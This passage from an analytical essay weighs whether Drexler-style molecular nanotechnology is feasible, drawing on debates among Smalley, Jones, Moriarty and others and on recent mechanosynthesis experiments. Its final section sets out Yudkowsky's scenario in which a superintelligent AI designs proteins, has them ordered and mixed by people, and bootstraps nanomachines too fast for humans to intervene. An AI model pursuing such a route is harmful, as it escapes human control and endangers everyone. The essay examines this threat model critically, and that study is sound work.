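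Drexler and Smalley agreed that using separate fingers for separate atoms would never work, and Smalley accepted that enzyme-like machinery can build precisely. He therefore had an argument against dry, mechanical molecular machines, but no general proof that molecular machines can't make things. His claim that enzyme-like machinery needs water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) includes a counterexample, the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in a region of intense electric field instead of ordinary water, although conditions in a plant membrane are still very different from those in a vacuum.

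An assembler that copies itself needs enough reliable reactions to make all its own parts, and neither man could say how many reactions were on Smalley's list. Cowie, Wong and colleagues (2026) have since demonstrated at least one of roughly the right kind. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, they transferred pairs of carbon atoms from molecules on a surface to chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon. The carbon came off where they wanted it, which refutes "sticky fingers" as a universal law but does little to show that many such reactions exist.

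### Jones and the soft machines of biology

Richard Jones made a different case at a debate in Nottingham in August 2005, published as Scott (2005), *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?*. He argued from physics that living cells are poor evidence for the kind of machines Drexler proposed.

Machines of everyday size obey Newton's law in its familiar form, in which force equals mass times acceleration:

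F = ma

For something the size of a protein in water, Jones said, inertia is almost negligible. Its motion follows a version of the Langevin equation:

F = γv + random force

Here v is the object's speed and γ measures the drag of the water. The random force comes from water molecules hitting the object from all sides, which makes it jiggle (Brownian motion). When the push stops, a machine's directed motion stops almost at once, but the jiggling continues. The same impacts make the machine flex internally. Surfaces that touch tend to stick, and proteins stick to nearly anything put into the body.

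An engineer in Drexler's tradition treats random molecular motion, stickiness and floppiness as interference and looks for stiffer materials, but cells make use of all three. Random motion brings molecules together in every possible arrangement, and sticky patches in the right places hold the correct one when it occurs, so the parts assemble themselves. Muscle proteins are floppy enough for collisions with the surrounding water to change their shape, and the muscle turns these changes into a pull. Jones's best example was ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main energy-carrying molecule. He put its efficiency at more than 95 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cells are made of soft materials only because evolution produced nothing better.

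J. Storrs Hall, then chief scientist at Nanorex, a company writing software to simulate molecular machines, used the same enzyme, ATP synthase, against him. It has a rotor and a shaft. Hall argued that physics at the molecular scale must favour mechanical engineering, since bacteria have propellers while fish don't, and dogs don't have wheels. He was right that rotation is useful at that scale, but the enzyme is made of soft protein and works in warm water, so it is poor evidence that a stiff version would do better in a vacuum.

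Jones limited his argument to machines at about room temperature with water around them, and said he could imagine Drexler's designs working in an ultra-high vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero. A dry, sealed nanofactory would escape the drag and the bombardment by water, though its parts would still vibrate and their surfaces would still attract one another. A nanobot in the bloodstream would face all of these problems. Jones later pointed out on his blog Soft Machines that the nearest thing to one in wide use is the particle that delivers messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines. The particle is soft and self-assembled, and its design does not derive from Drexler's gears.

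### Six challenges

By the end of 2005, Jones had tired of a dispute in which critics thought the errors too obvious to discuss and supporters replied that *Nanosystems* had already dealt with everything. In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he listed six problems and named the research that could resolve each one.

Jones first asked whether the parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have no neighbours on one side, and they often rearrange themselves into a pattern that simple models fail to predict. Drexler's gears and bearings are so small that much of their material is surface, and many of their bonds are under strain. The design software treated a part as stable if each atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was too distorted. Experiments gave reason to doubt this, since some small diamond clusters have a coating of graphite-like carbon. A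 part doesn't have to be in its most stable form to be useful, as long as rearranging it would take much more energy than is available. Jones wanted quantum-chemistry calculations for specific parts, followed by simulations in which bonds could break. One way round the problem is to choose surfaces that don't rearrange. In Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, Jones gives surface stability as a main reason why diamond coated with hydrogen is by far the best candidate material.

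Jones's next concern was heat, which makes even a stiff tool tip wobble by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. He agreed that *Nanosystems* calculates this wobble correctly, but objected that a steady tip is necessary and may not be sufficient, and that Drexler had applied the calculation to only one component. The Nanorex simulations pinned the machines to fixed points, whereas a real mounting would also wobble.

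The mounting matters more than one might expect. An arm on a flexible base behaves like two springs joined end to end, and their combined stiffness follows from

1/k_total = 1/k_arm + 1/k_mount

If both have a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, their combined stiffness is 5. The wobble rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 nanometres, but halving the stiffness makes a miss by one carbon atom nearly a million times more likely, as in the earlier calculation. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, from Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration, calls for positioning that is repeatable to between 0.02 and 0.05 nanometres, so vibration alone could account for much of the allowed error. Cooling would help, because the wobble varies with the square root of the temperature. Going from 300 kelvin to 3 cuts it tenfold,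 as much as making the arm a hundred times stiffer.

Jones asked for simulations of whole mechanisms, including their mountings, at realistic temperatures. Drexler's defenders have done some of this for single tools. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits* cites a study in which Peng and colleagues simulated the positional uncertainty of a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond and derived the tolerances the tool would need.

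Small error rates matter because a part requires many placements. If each placement fails independently with probability e and nothing corrects the failures, the share of flawless parts after N placements is (1 − e)^N. The table applies this formula to a gear of 3,500 atoms and to Drexler's four-million-atom arm, assuming one placement per atom.

| Errors per placement | Flawless gears | Flawless arms |
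|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3% | practically none |
| One in a million | 99.7% | 2% |
| One in a billion | over 99.999% | 99.6% |

An error rate that is very good for gears is far too high for arms. Drexler proposes designing machines to tolerate some defects and including spares. That helps if most errors are harmless, but nobody knows what fraction would be harmless.

Friction was third on Jones's list. Small machines have a lot of surface for their volume, and when engineers shrink ordinary machinery towards this scale, parts drag or stick permanently. Drexler expected clean, perfect diamond surfaces to slide easily, and Jones thought their friction would be low by everyday standards. But *Nanosystems* had estimated much less friction than other scientists found when they simulated the same kind of sliding. Because the machines would run so fast in so little space, even modest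 friction could heat them enough to make their parts rearrange. Jones wanted Drexler's supporters to use the newer research on nanoscale friction and to simulate simple driven machines. At Nottingham, Hall said that it was easy to design a device that would overheat in milliseconds, and apparently also possible to design one that was more than 99 per cent efficient. He admitted that existing models of the forces between atoms gave very poor results in many of the cases that interested him. He was developing a new model, but wouldn't trust his life to it until experiments had checked it.

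The machines also need a motor. *Nanosystems* outlines an ingenious one that runs on static electricity, like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. It picks up charge as electrons jump a tiny gap between different materials. The current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so the parts need very exact spacing, which heat disturbs. If the materials include metals, their surfaces may also rearrange. Jones asked for a design that specifies every atom, and for a test of it. David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had already pointed to an electric motor that Alex Zettl and colleagues built around nested carbon nanotubes. That motor shows that small rotors can turn, but its makers shaped it by etching, and it was not the motor Drexler's factory would use.

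The fifth problem Jones raised was contamination. Reactive tools need an almost perfect vacuum, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen can bond to them and ruin them. But a factory has to take in raw materials and let out products. Drexler proposed rotors with pockets shaped to fit only the wanted molecule, and cited the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that this is possible. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they make mistakes that a cell can tolerate. He asked for a rigid valve, designed molecule by molecule, that would admit one substance and keep out water and oxygen completely.

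The Nanofactory Collaboration's figures partly address this objection. In a typical laboratory ultra-high vacuum, an exposed reactive site lasts about 1,000 seconds before something hits it. A sealed box of 10,000 cubic microns at the same pressure would contain, on average, less than one stray molecule, so a very small workspace could be extremely clean once someone had built and emptied it. But the Collaboration lists molecules escaping from the walls and seals as a problem that still needs study, and Forrest mentioned that hydrogen slowly leaks through diamond-like materials.

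Jones's last question was how to get from existing tools to such machines. Freitas wanted to build them with scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface, while Drexler preferred to start with soft, protein-like machines and then switch to hard ones. Jones could see no way to make that switch, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible environments. This challenges premise 2, about a path from existing tools, and could prevent the project from succeeding even if every finished machine would work.

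Jones told a reader of his blog that his list of six problems was what he might write as referee for a $50 million research proposal. He would reject it, offer $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. Three years later he wrote a critical article for IEEE Spectrum, and Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, replied that several of his points were well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers". Their own list of unsolved problems is much longer than his and includes both the stability of small diamond parts and the thermal effects on placement, so they differ from Jones mainly over how likely anyone is to solve them.

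### Moriarty and Phoenix

The most detailed argument was about Freitas's proposal for making the first diamond-building tool, which was specific enough to criticise. A suitable molecule would sit on a surface while diamond grew on the molecule from a carbon-bearing gas, forming an upside-down pyramid that could serve as a handle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who moves single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, sent an eight-page critique to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which promoted Drexler's ideas. Jones introduced the critique in December 2004 in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines, and by late January the correspondence had reached 56 pages.

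Moriarty doubted that the diamond would grow into a pyramid, as Freitas needed it to. Phoenix had said that experiments already demonstrated the growth process, but those experiments produced diamond crystals from seed molecules, not pyramids. Phoenix then turned to Freitas's alternative, pressing a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting it bond wherever it could. Freitas himself had called the resulting tool inferior, because its maker would have little control over how many molecules attached or which way they pointed.

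This stemmed from a dispute about what counts as a design. Drexler had worked out the factory's upper levels in detail, including its arms, conveyors and computers. Moriarty and Jones wanted its "machine language", meaning the sequence of chemical steps, such as removing a hydrogen atom from point A, fetching a building block, bonding it at A and replacing the hydrogen. When Moriarty challenged a step, the usual reply was that another reaction would do instead. Jones observed that each substitution takes the project further from a machine that can build almost anything. Phoenix argued that the levels can be partly separated, because even a complex system behaves predictably within certain ranges, and above a few nanometres an engineer can often work with a part's mechanical properties alone. Another commenter compared this to transistors, which engineers use without going back to the quantum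 mechanics. Engineers can do that because transistors' behaviour has been measured, but nobody had comparable measurements for the chemical steps.

In a later discussion at Soft Machines, Moriarty argued that few materials were likely to be workable. The surface must have almost no loose bonds, its atoms must stay in place, and its bonds must point in definite directions, which rules out most of the periodic table. The surface chemistry also determines what shapes the larger parts can have, so an engineer cannot design those parts independently of the chemistry. Reliability narrows the choice further because, above absolute zero, a surface with some defects is thermodynamically favoured over a perfect one. A diamond-building tool that Freitas and Merkle simulated succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million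 attempts.

Moriarty also revived and improved the "fat fingers" objection. *Nanosystems* has a diagram in which two tools approach one hydrogen atom at right angles. Moriarty argued that even tips rounded to a radius of one nanometre would be too wide for both to fit. The programmer Hal Finney replied in the comments at Soft Machines that Drexler was describing a mature technology, so the bluntness of existing tips was irrelevant. To refute the diagram, Moriarty would have to show that no possible tool could be slender, stiff and stable enough. Finney was right about what the diagram claimed, but his defence doesn't help anyone build the first tools, because it relies on tips that only a later generation of machines could make.

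Jones concluded that Freitas's proposal would probably fail in its original form, but praised him for making one that people could test. Phoenix later felt that he had conceded too easily and remained unsure whether the outlook was so bleak. Moriarty, one of the best-informed critics of Drexler's programme, became more critical of it, though he rejected a commenter's suggestion that Drexler was a crank. He also expected that a limited number of steps would work on a well-chosen surface, such as hydrogen-coated diamond or hydrogen-coated silicon. Cowie and colleagues placed their carbon on hydrogen-coated silicon, so their result, though impressive, is within what Moriarty had already accepted as possible.

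### The National Research Council's review

Drexler had been asking for an independent scientific review since at least 2003, when Congress passed the law that led to the National Academies review mentioned earlier. Oddly, Congress asked in the law whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing, although cells use self-assembly and Drexler's factory is meant to replace it with mechanical control. A committee of the academies' National Research Council chose to answer the broader question as well, and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* in 2006.

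The committee called self-assembly feasible for materials and devices of moderate complexity, since manufacturers already use it to make membranes and simple medical sensors. It also found that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, and that the chance of at least one serious mistake grows with the number of parts, until almost none of the products work. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting good components from bad ones between stages. Any machine that builds complicated things from molecules would need a similar sorting step, whether it was made of soft or hard materials.

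In assessing Drexler's proposals, the committee found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom, which researchers had already done slowly on silicon. If the smallest features in mass production kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. But making large objects cheaply by placing molecules would require very few errors, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency all at once. Drexler had offered technical arguments that machines could achieve this, but the committee could not assess them properly because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Moriarty had made the same complaint at Nottingham, saying there had not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*.

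The committee would not vouch for Drexler's performance figures because they had not been tested by experiment. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and with studies of space elevators. The comparison was apt for an untested proposal, since rockets later reached space but no space elevator has been built.

Supporters took the National Academies report fairly well. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* describes it as "quite good" by the standards of earlier reports from Washington and welcomes its call for experiments. Freitas and Merkle presented their list of technical challenges as a direct response to the committee's request for a research plan.

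### Three verdicts on premise 1

Smalley is the main proponent of the view that physics forbids assemblers. He wrote that one "cannot be built", but his letters support a narrower claim, that dry mechanical chemistry will work for only a few reactions. If those included the reactions an assembler needs, his argument would fail. None of the later critics relied on a law of nature that rules out assemblers.

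Jones believes that powerful molecular machines are possible but will look little like Drexler's. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he answers "Yes" when asked whether people will make working machines on the scale of single molecules. Asked to imagine a nanobot, he pictured something like a bacterium. In *The future of nanotechnology*, he also thinks "grey goo" unlikely but expects great benefits from what he calls radical nanotechnology. On this view, a superintelligence could make remarkable devices, but they would probably need water and mild temperatures and have many of the same limits as bacteria. Premise 1, which requires machines far more capable than cells, would be at best partly true.

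Freitas and Merkle think Drexler's kind of machine is possible but very hard to build. If they are right, premise 1 holds, and the remaining doubts are about how it would be developed and how quickly. Moriarty's position is between theirs and Jones's, since he accepts a few mechanical steps on a few surfaces but doubts that they will extend to most of chemistry. The National Research Council committee declined to choose between these views, which was reasonable because the answer depended on which reactions work and how often they go wrong, and nobody had measured either.

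The objections are also more serious for some machines than for others. A sealed factory that is kept cold, clean and supplied with pure chemicals avoids some of Jones's problems and reduces others. A self-copying machine that operates outdoors has to overcome all of them at once, while exposed to rain, dust and uncontrolled temperatures.

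## What laboratories have been able to build

Premise 2 is that existing tools are good enough to start on a path to machines like Drexler's. Drexler's route through soft molecules such as protein and DNA has produced results steadily for decades, while Freitas's route, which uses scanning probe microscopes to build hard structures directly, had produced very few until 2025.

### Moving single atoms

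In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap. The resulting current reveals the height of the surface atom by atom, and the same tip can drag atoms. According to the hobbyist wiki diyhpl.us, the experiment took place a few degrees above absolute zero and formed no covalent bonds. In 2003 Oyabu and colleagues broke and remade covalent bonds with an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip. They pulled one silicon atom out of a silicon surface and put an atom back in the same place.

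A related technique already makes working devices. Researchers coat silicon with hydrogen, use electrons from a microscope's tip to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) lists single-atom transistors and quantum gates among the results. The technique's weak point is that the chemistry still depends on random collisions, which Drexler wanted to eliminate. The gas molecules hit the surface in random orientations, and so far researchers have achieved truly atomic placement with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

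### The Nanofactory Collaboration

Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001 to get from experiments like these to a desktop factory. The plan had four steps:

1. Demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond.
2. Use it to build complex structures under computer control.
3. Run huge numbers of tools in parallel.
4. Build a factory that can make many products, including another factory.

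The founders expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

Nearly everything the group produced was computational. The Nanofactory Collaboration gives "theory" as the role of many participants, and its publication list still describes a book on diamond mechanosynthesis as "in preparation". Its most important result was the "minimal toolset" that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 after three years of calculations. An earlier scheme by Merkle required at least six elements and an unspecified metal, and left many reactions incomplete. The new one used nine molecular tools containing only carbon, hydrogen and germanium, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*. The three main tools remove hydrogen from a surface, add hydrogen to it and place pairs of carbon atoms on it. The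 other six are mostly spent or half-loaded versions of these.

In theory, the nine tools can build diamond and more of themselves. That would solve the chemical part of self-copying, but the tools would not copy the arm, the motors, the computer or the vacuum chamber. In any early experiment, those would be parts of an ordinary laboratory microscope.

### Setting two carbon atoms on diamond

The tool for placing carbon received the most study. The Foresight Institute's archive lists a first paper on it in August 2003, and in 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated its operation. The tool consists of small cages of carbon atoms, with germanium or silicon at the two corners that hold the pair of carbon atoms to be placed. Both elements bond to carbon more weakly than carbon bonds to itself, so the designers hoped the tool would release the pair at the right moment.

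They calculated the energy of the system at each stage with density functional theory, a standard approximation for the behaviour of electrons in molecules. When the tool presses the carbon pair onto bare diamond, bonds form and the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts, so this stage should happen readily. (One electronvolt is about forty times the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature.) Withdrawing the tool and leaving the carbon behind requires overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 electronvolts. The microscope can supply that energy by pulling, but the pull can also tear the carbon back off the diamond. This returns the system to its starting arrangement, which has less energy than the intended result.

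The team then simulated the atoms' motion as the tool withdrew. The germanium tool left the carbon behind only one time in five, and the silicon tool never did. The team attributed the occasional success to the simulated atoms' combined internal energy of about 17 electronvolts, which was enough to overcome an extra barrier of about 1 electronvolt some of the time. They concluded that the germanium tool was good enough for a proof of concept but not for manufacturing. The calculations also revealed a problem for the plan's third step. Tools working in parallel would have to stay well apart, because two tools that meet can fuse together, and one tool can disable itself by pulling hydrogen off another.

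In 2006 Peng and colleagues reported that, in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool reliably left its carbon on the diamond. This is possible, even though it seems odd for the system to end up in the higher-energy state every time. A molecule under tension breaks at whichever bond gives way first, and that break need not lead to the lowest energy. Because the two simulations disagreed, an experiment was needed to settle the question.

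### Moriarty's experiments

Philip Moriarty, the critic of Freitas's first tool proposal, set out to test diamond mechanosynthesis. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funding body, had given him £1.53 million (about $3 million) over five years for the work. The grant covered one postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and a new low-temperature microscope. The project had grown out of his discussions with Freitas, who was one of his partners, along with Merkle and others.

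Moriarty gave up on diamond after ten months because his team could not reliably image its surface in atomic detail. Apparently only one group had ever done so. Without such images, an experimenter cannot choose a site for the carbon or check afterwards whether it arrived. Years of calculations about the best tool for diamond were therefore of no immediate use.

The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to image, and used the microscope tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth between two tilted positions by mechanical force alone. This was a form of controlled mechanical chemistry, but it added no atoms to the surface. In January 2015 Moriarty was still seeking funding to build a nanoparticle one atom at a time. *Mechanochemistry at the Single Bond Limit*, the proposal he published with Jarvis and colleagues, calls this goal "exceptionally challenging". By then the Collaboration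 had largely stopped publishing and had not placed a single carbon atom on diamond.

### A microscope turned upside down

Freitas and Merkle continued their work at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. The company has released three papers since December 2025 that list both men as authors, including the one by Cowie and colleagues that counts against Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection.

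The company's main advance was a way to know exactly what the tool looks like. In an ordinary tunnelling microscope, the tip is a metal point whose outermost atoms are uncertain and may change whenever it touches something. CBN reversed this arrangement by moving a silicon chip with an atomically flat summit over a second silicon surface, where sparsely scattered molecules stand upright. When the chip passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the chip. The molecule is also the tool. It has three legs that grip the surface, a rigid cage with a germanium atom at the top, and two carbon atoms above the germanium, under a protective cap of iodine.

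To place the carbon, the operator first uses a higher voltage to remove the iodine and expose a reactive end. The operator then lines up the chosen site on the chip with the molecule, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two together. If nothing happens, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper. Once the image changes, the operator moves the chip to an unused molecule, which gives a new image of the site and can be used for the next step.

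Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove hydrogen atoms. Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-coated silicon, then added a second pair on top of the first, producing upright loops of four carbon atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues added carbon to bare silicon and also removed silicon from it.

| Operation | Intended result |
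|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 attempts |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 63 of 63 at 4 kelvin, 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin |

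The same tool placed carbon correctly 93 per cent of the time on prepared hydrogen-coated silicon but only 54 per cent of the time on bare silicon, so preparing the site matters as much as the tool. When Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it stopped depositing carbon and instead removed a silicon atom on every attempt.

The results also show that bond energies alone were a poor guide to where the carbon would end up. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was slightly stronger than its bond to the silicon, at 5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts, which should, if anything, have favored its return to the tool. In practice, it stayed on the silicon more than nine times out of ten.

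These are the best results the field has had, and they complete the first step of the Collaboration's plan, though on silicon instead of diamond. They also begin the second step, since Cowie and colleagues placed nine carbon pairs in the shape of an X. Jones's claim in Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life* that there has been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology is now too harsh.

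Laboratories are still very far from building a part with millions of atoms. The four carbon-placing steps on hydrogen-coated silicon, done in sequence, would all succeed about 70 per cent of the time. A hundred steps with a 93 per cent success rate each would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Even the record of 100 successes in 100 attempts is statistically compatible with a failure rate of around 3 per cent, which is far too high for such a part unless mistakes can be corrected. Correction is possible in principle because the operator inspects the site after every step, and Blue and colleagues once found and removed a stray silicon atom. But inspection takes time, and the microscope works on only one site at a time.

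Each tool molecule also works only once. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic review from a cryonics site, lists reloadable tools, parallel operation and independent replication among the things still missing. Future Timeline (2026) adds that the carbon paper has not yet been peer reviewed. The papers report experiments on a few atoms at a time. Their references to "scalable" fabrication and three-dimensional carbon structures describe what the company hopes to do. Enthusiasts sometimes mention Atomic Machines, a California company, as a competitor, but it advertises its "Matter Compiler" for making micromachines, which are far larger than single molecules.

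Conventional chemists have found new ways to make tiny diamonds without positioning individual atoms or molecules. Fu, Nakamuro and Nakamura (2025), in *Rapid, low-temperature nanodiamond formation by electron-beam activation of adamantane C–H bonds*, used an electron beam to turn crystals of adamantane, the smallest diamondoid molecule, into nanodiamond in tens of seconds. Liang, Ender and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up synthesis of molecular nanodiamond from nanographene*, made nanodiamond from small sheets of carbon. Such methods might one day supply raw material or handles for tools, but they produce plain lumps of diamond rather than the particular shapes needed for gears or bearings.

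### DNA, molecular motors and proteins

Work with soft molecules has the opposite strengths. The best-developed technique is DNA origami, which grew out of DNA nanotechnology, a field the chemist Ned Seeman founded. A designer mixes a single strand of DNA about 7,000 units long with short strands that each stick to two or more chosen places on it, pulling it into shape as the mixture cools. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, report that researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way. One small batch yields about a trillion copies, they report, while CBN makes one structure at a time.

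DNA origami falls short of the "atomic precision" that the survey attributes to it. A typical flat sheet has about 200 points where a designer can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore six or seven nanometres apart, roughly forty times the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. DNA is also floppy, though coatings of silica or metal can stiffen it. Recent work has focused on production. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an unsigned newsletter, reports new rules for folding origami faster and with fewer failures, and a method for designing structures a thousandth of a millimetre across.

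Chemists have also built moving machines out of small molecules. Jean-Pierre Sauvage linked two ring-shaped molecules in 1983, Fraser Stoddart put a ring on a molecular axle in 1991, and Ben Feringa made a rotor that keeps turning in one direction in 1999. The three shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A British group later made a molecular arm that picks up a small cargo molecule on one side of a platform and sets it down on the other. This comes closer to Drexler's assembler than a motor does, but the arm carries one kind of cargo between two fixed positions, and a chemist has to change the acidity of the solution for every move.

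The protein part of Drexler's 1981 plan has gone best. DeepMind's AlphaFold program, released in 2018 and greatly improved in 2020, largely solved the problem of predicting how a natural protein chain folds, and related AI systems now design new proteins. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* (2023), an essay from an investment firm, says that a few AI-designed enzymes have outperformed natural ones. The designed proteins are also fairly easy to make, because cells build them. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, some 300 times faster than a tabletop synthesiser. However, most of the demand comes from medicine. For its commercial news, Brevix's June 2026 issue covered a new company, Skape Bio, that designs small proteins to act on receptors in human cells. Such a company has little reason to develop proteins that assemble diamond.

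None of these technologies is close to a general-purpose machine that copies itself, for different reasons in each case.

| Technology | What it does well | What prevents it from copying itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen patterning of silicon | Puts single atoms into working devices | Handles a few elements, and needs a microscope that it cannot build |
| CBN's molecular tools | Form chosen bonds at chosen sites | Work once each, one site at a time, and cannot make more tools |
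| DNA origami | Makes a trillion copies at once | Needs ready-made strands, and folds them without building new ones |
| Synthetic motors and arms | Repeat a controlled movement | Chemists have to make every part by ordinary synthesis |
| Designed proteins | Take on a huge range of shapes and functions | Depend on a living cell or a laboratory to make them |

Living cells are the only molecular machines that copy themselves from simple ingredients. Soft machines would have to build the first hard ones to get beyond the limits of biology, but none of the machines in the table has built a diamond-like part by pressing reactive molecules into place. Contrary Research quotes Drexler as saying in 2022 that researchers were still building tools to build the tools that would build the tools they need.

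### Forecasts and excuses

People who understood the theory best have repeatedly expected the machines too soon.

| Forecast | Expected | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers within 10 to 50 years | Ten years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | Brain nanobots that transmit experiences, around 2030 | No working nanobot of this kind |
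| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Missed |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | First three steps by 2023, commercial factories by 2030 | First step done on silicon, second barely begun |

Proponents reply that nobody paid for the work. J. Storrs Hall, who argued with Jones at Nottingham, thinks a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough, and he blames the scientific establishment for withholding it. Jones agrees that American scientists treated Drexler unfairly. But he thinks that if Hall's figure were right, some government in Europe or the Far East would have spent the money.

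This reply assumes that other governments would have recognised a good investment, but governments often miss them. The field has certainly had little funding. Moriarty's grant, the largest the Collaboration could cite, was about one three-thousandth of what Hall wanted. CBN's recent success also gives Hall's argument some support. Its carbon paper has 47 authors, compared with a team of six at Nottingham, and the company made its own chips, synthesised its own molecules and built much of its own equipment. Damian Allis, a co-author, had worked on the theory for more than 22 years before he could report an experimental result, and a larger team might have produced one sooner.

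But Moriarty gave up on diamond at Nottingham because he could not see the surface, not because of money. He still had four years of funding left. CBN avoided that problem by using silicon and solved the problem of unreliable tips with a new kind of microscope. Both cases support Jones's second explanation, that Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties. They also suggest that people can overcome some of those difficulties, given enough time and equipment.

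His third explanation, that Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, is harder to judge. Soft Machines points out that Feringa's motors and Seeman's DNA structures were both made in the laboratory while Drexler's machines remained on paper, and that both owe more to biology than to mechanical engineering. But soft molecules also had medical uses, and thousands of chemists and biologists already knew how to handle them, so work on them would probably have advanced faster even if hard machines were equally practical. CBN's results don't refute Jones either, because the company placed its carbon in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, very close to the conditions under which he had said he could imagine Drexler's designs working.

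The first half of premise 2, that existing tools can make a start, now looks right. The second half, that the path continues all the way to a self-copying machine, has almost no experimental support. To build even one of the arms that Drexler's factory needs, CBN would have to scale its method from a few dozen carefully placed atoms to millions, and from one microscope to vast numbers of tools working in parallel. A superintelligence would start from the same position, but with much better ideas about what to try next.

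## Whether thinking can replace experiments

Premise 3 is that the work remaining before Drexler's machines can be built is mainly thinking, so a superintelligence could finish it in the days or months that the scenario allows. If most of that work has to be done in a laboratory, the same AI would need years.

### The ordered-protein route

Yudkowsky (2007) described a fast route to nanotechnology in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI learns to design proteins that fold into whatever shapes it needs, orders the molecules from commercial laboratories and gets someone to mix them. The proteins assemble themselves into crude machines, and each generation of machines builds a better one until they no longer need protein. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week from the day a fast AI could solve the protein-folding problem. An AI that thought a million times faster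 than a person would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week. The engineering is close to Drexler's 1981 plan, in which soft machines build hard ones, and Yudkowsky's main addition was the pace.

He told the story from the other side in *That Alien Message* (2008), where humans play the part of the AI and discover that they live in a simulation run by slow, not very intelligent aliens. The humans get onto the aliens' internet, read a handful of physics papers, spend about a century solving the alien version of protein folding, and build machines in three stages. All of this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. Most humans spend that time frozen, because every step has to wait for the aliens to act.

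Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) repeats the route in a few lines and calls it a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would probably find something better. *Contra EY*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that he gives no timetable but implies that people would have no time to intervene.

### Why he and Soares expect it to be quick

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human on existing hardware. This is far slower than the AI in the story, but at that speed it could still do about 190 years of thinking in a week. Their best guess is that the engineering is "mostly" a cognitive challenge and that the testing phase wouldn't be very long, though they don't estimate its length.

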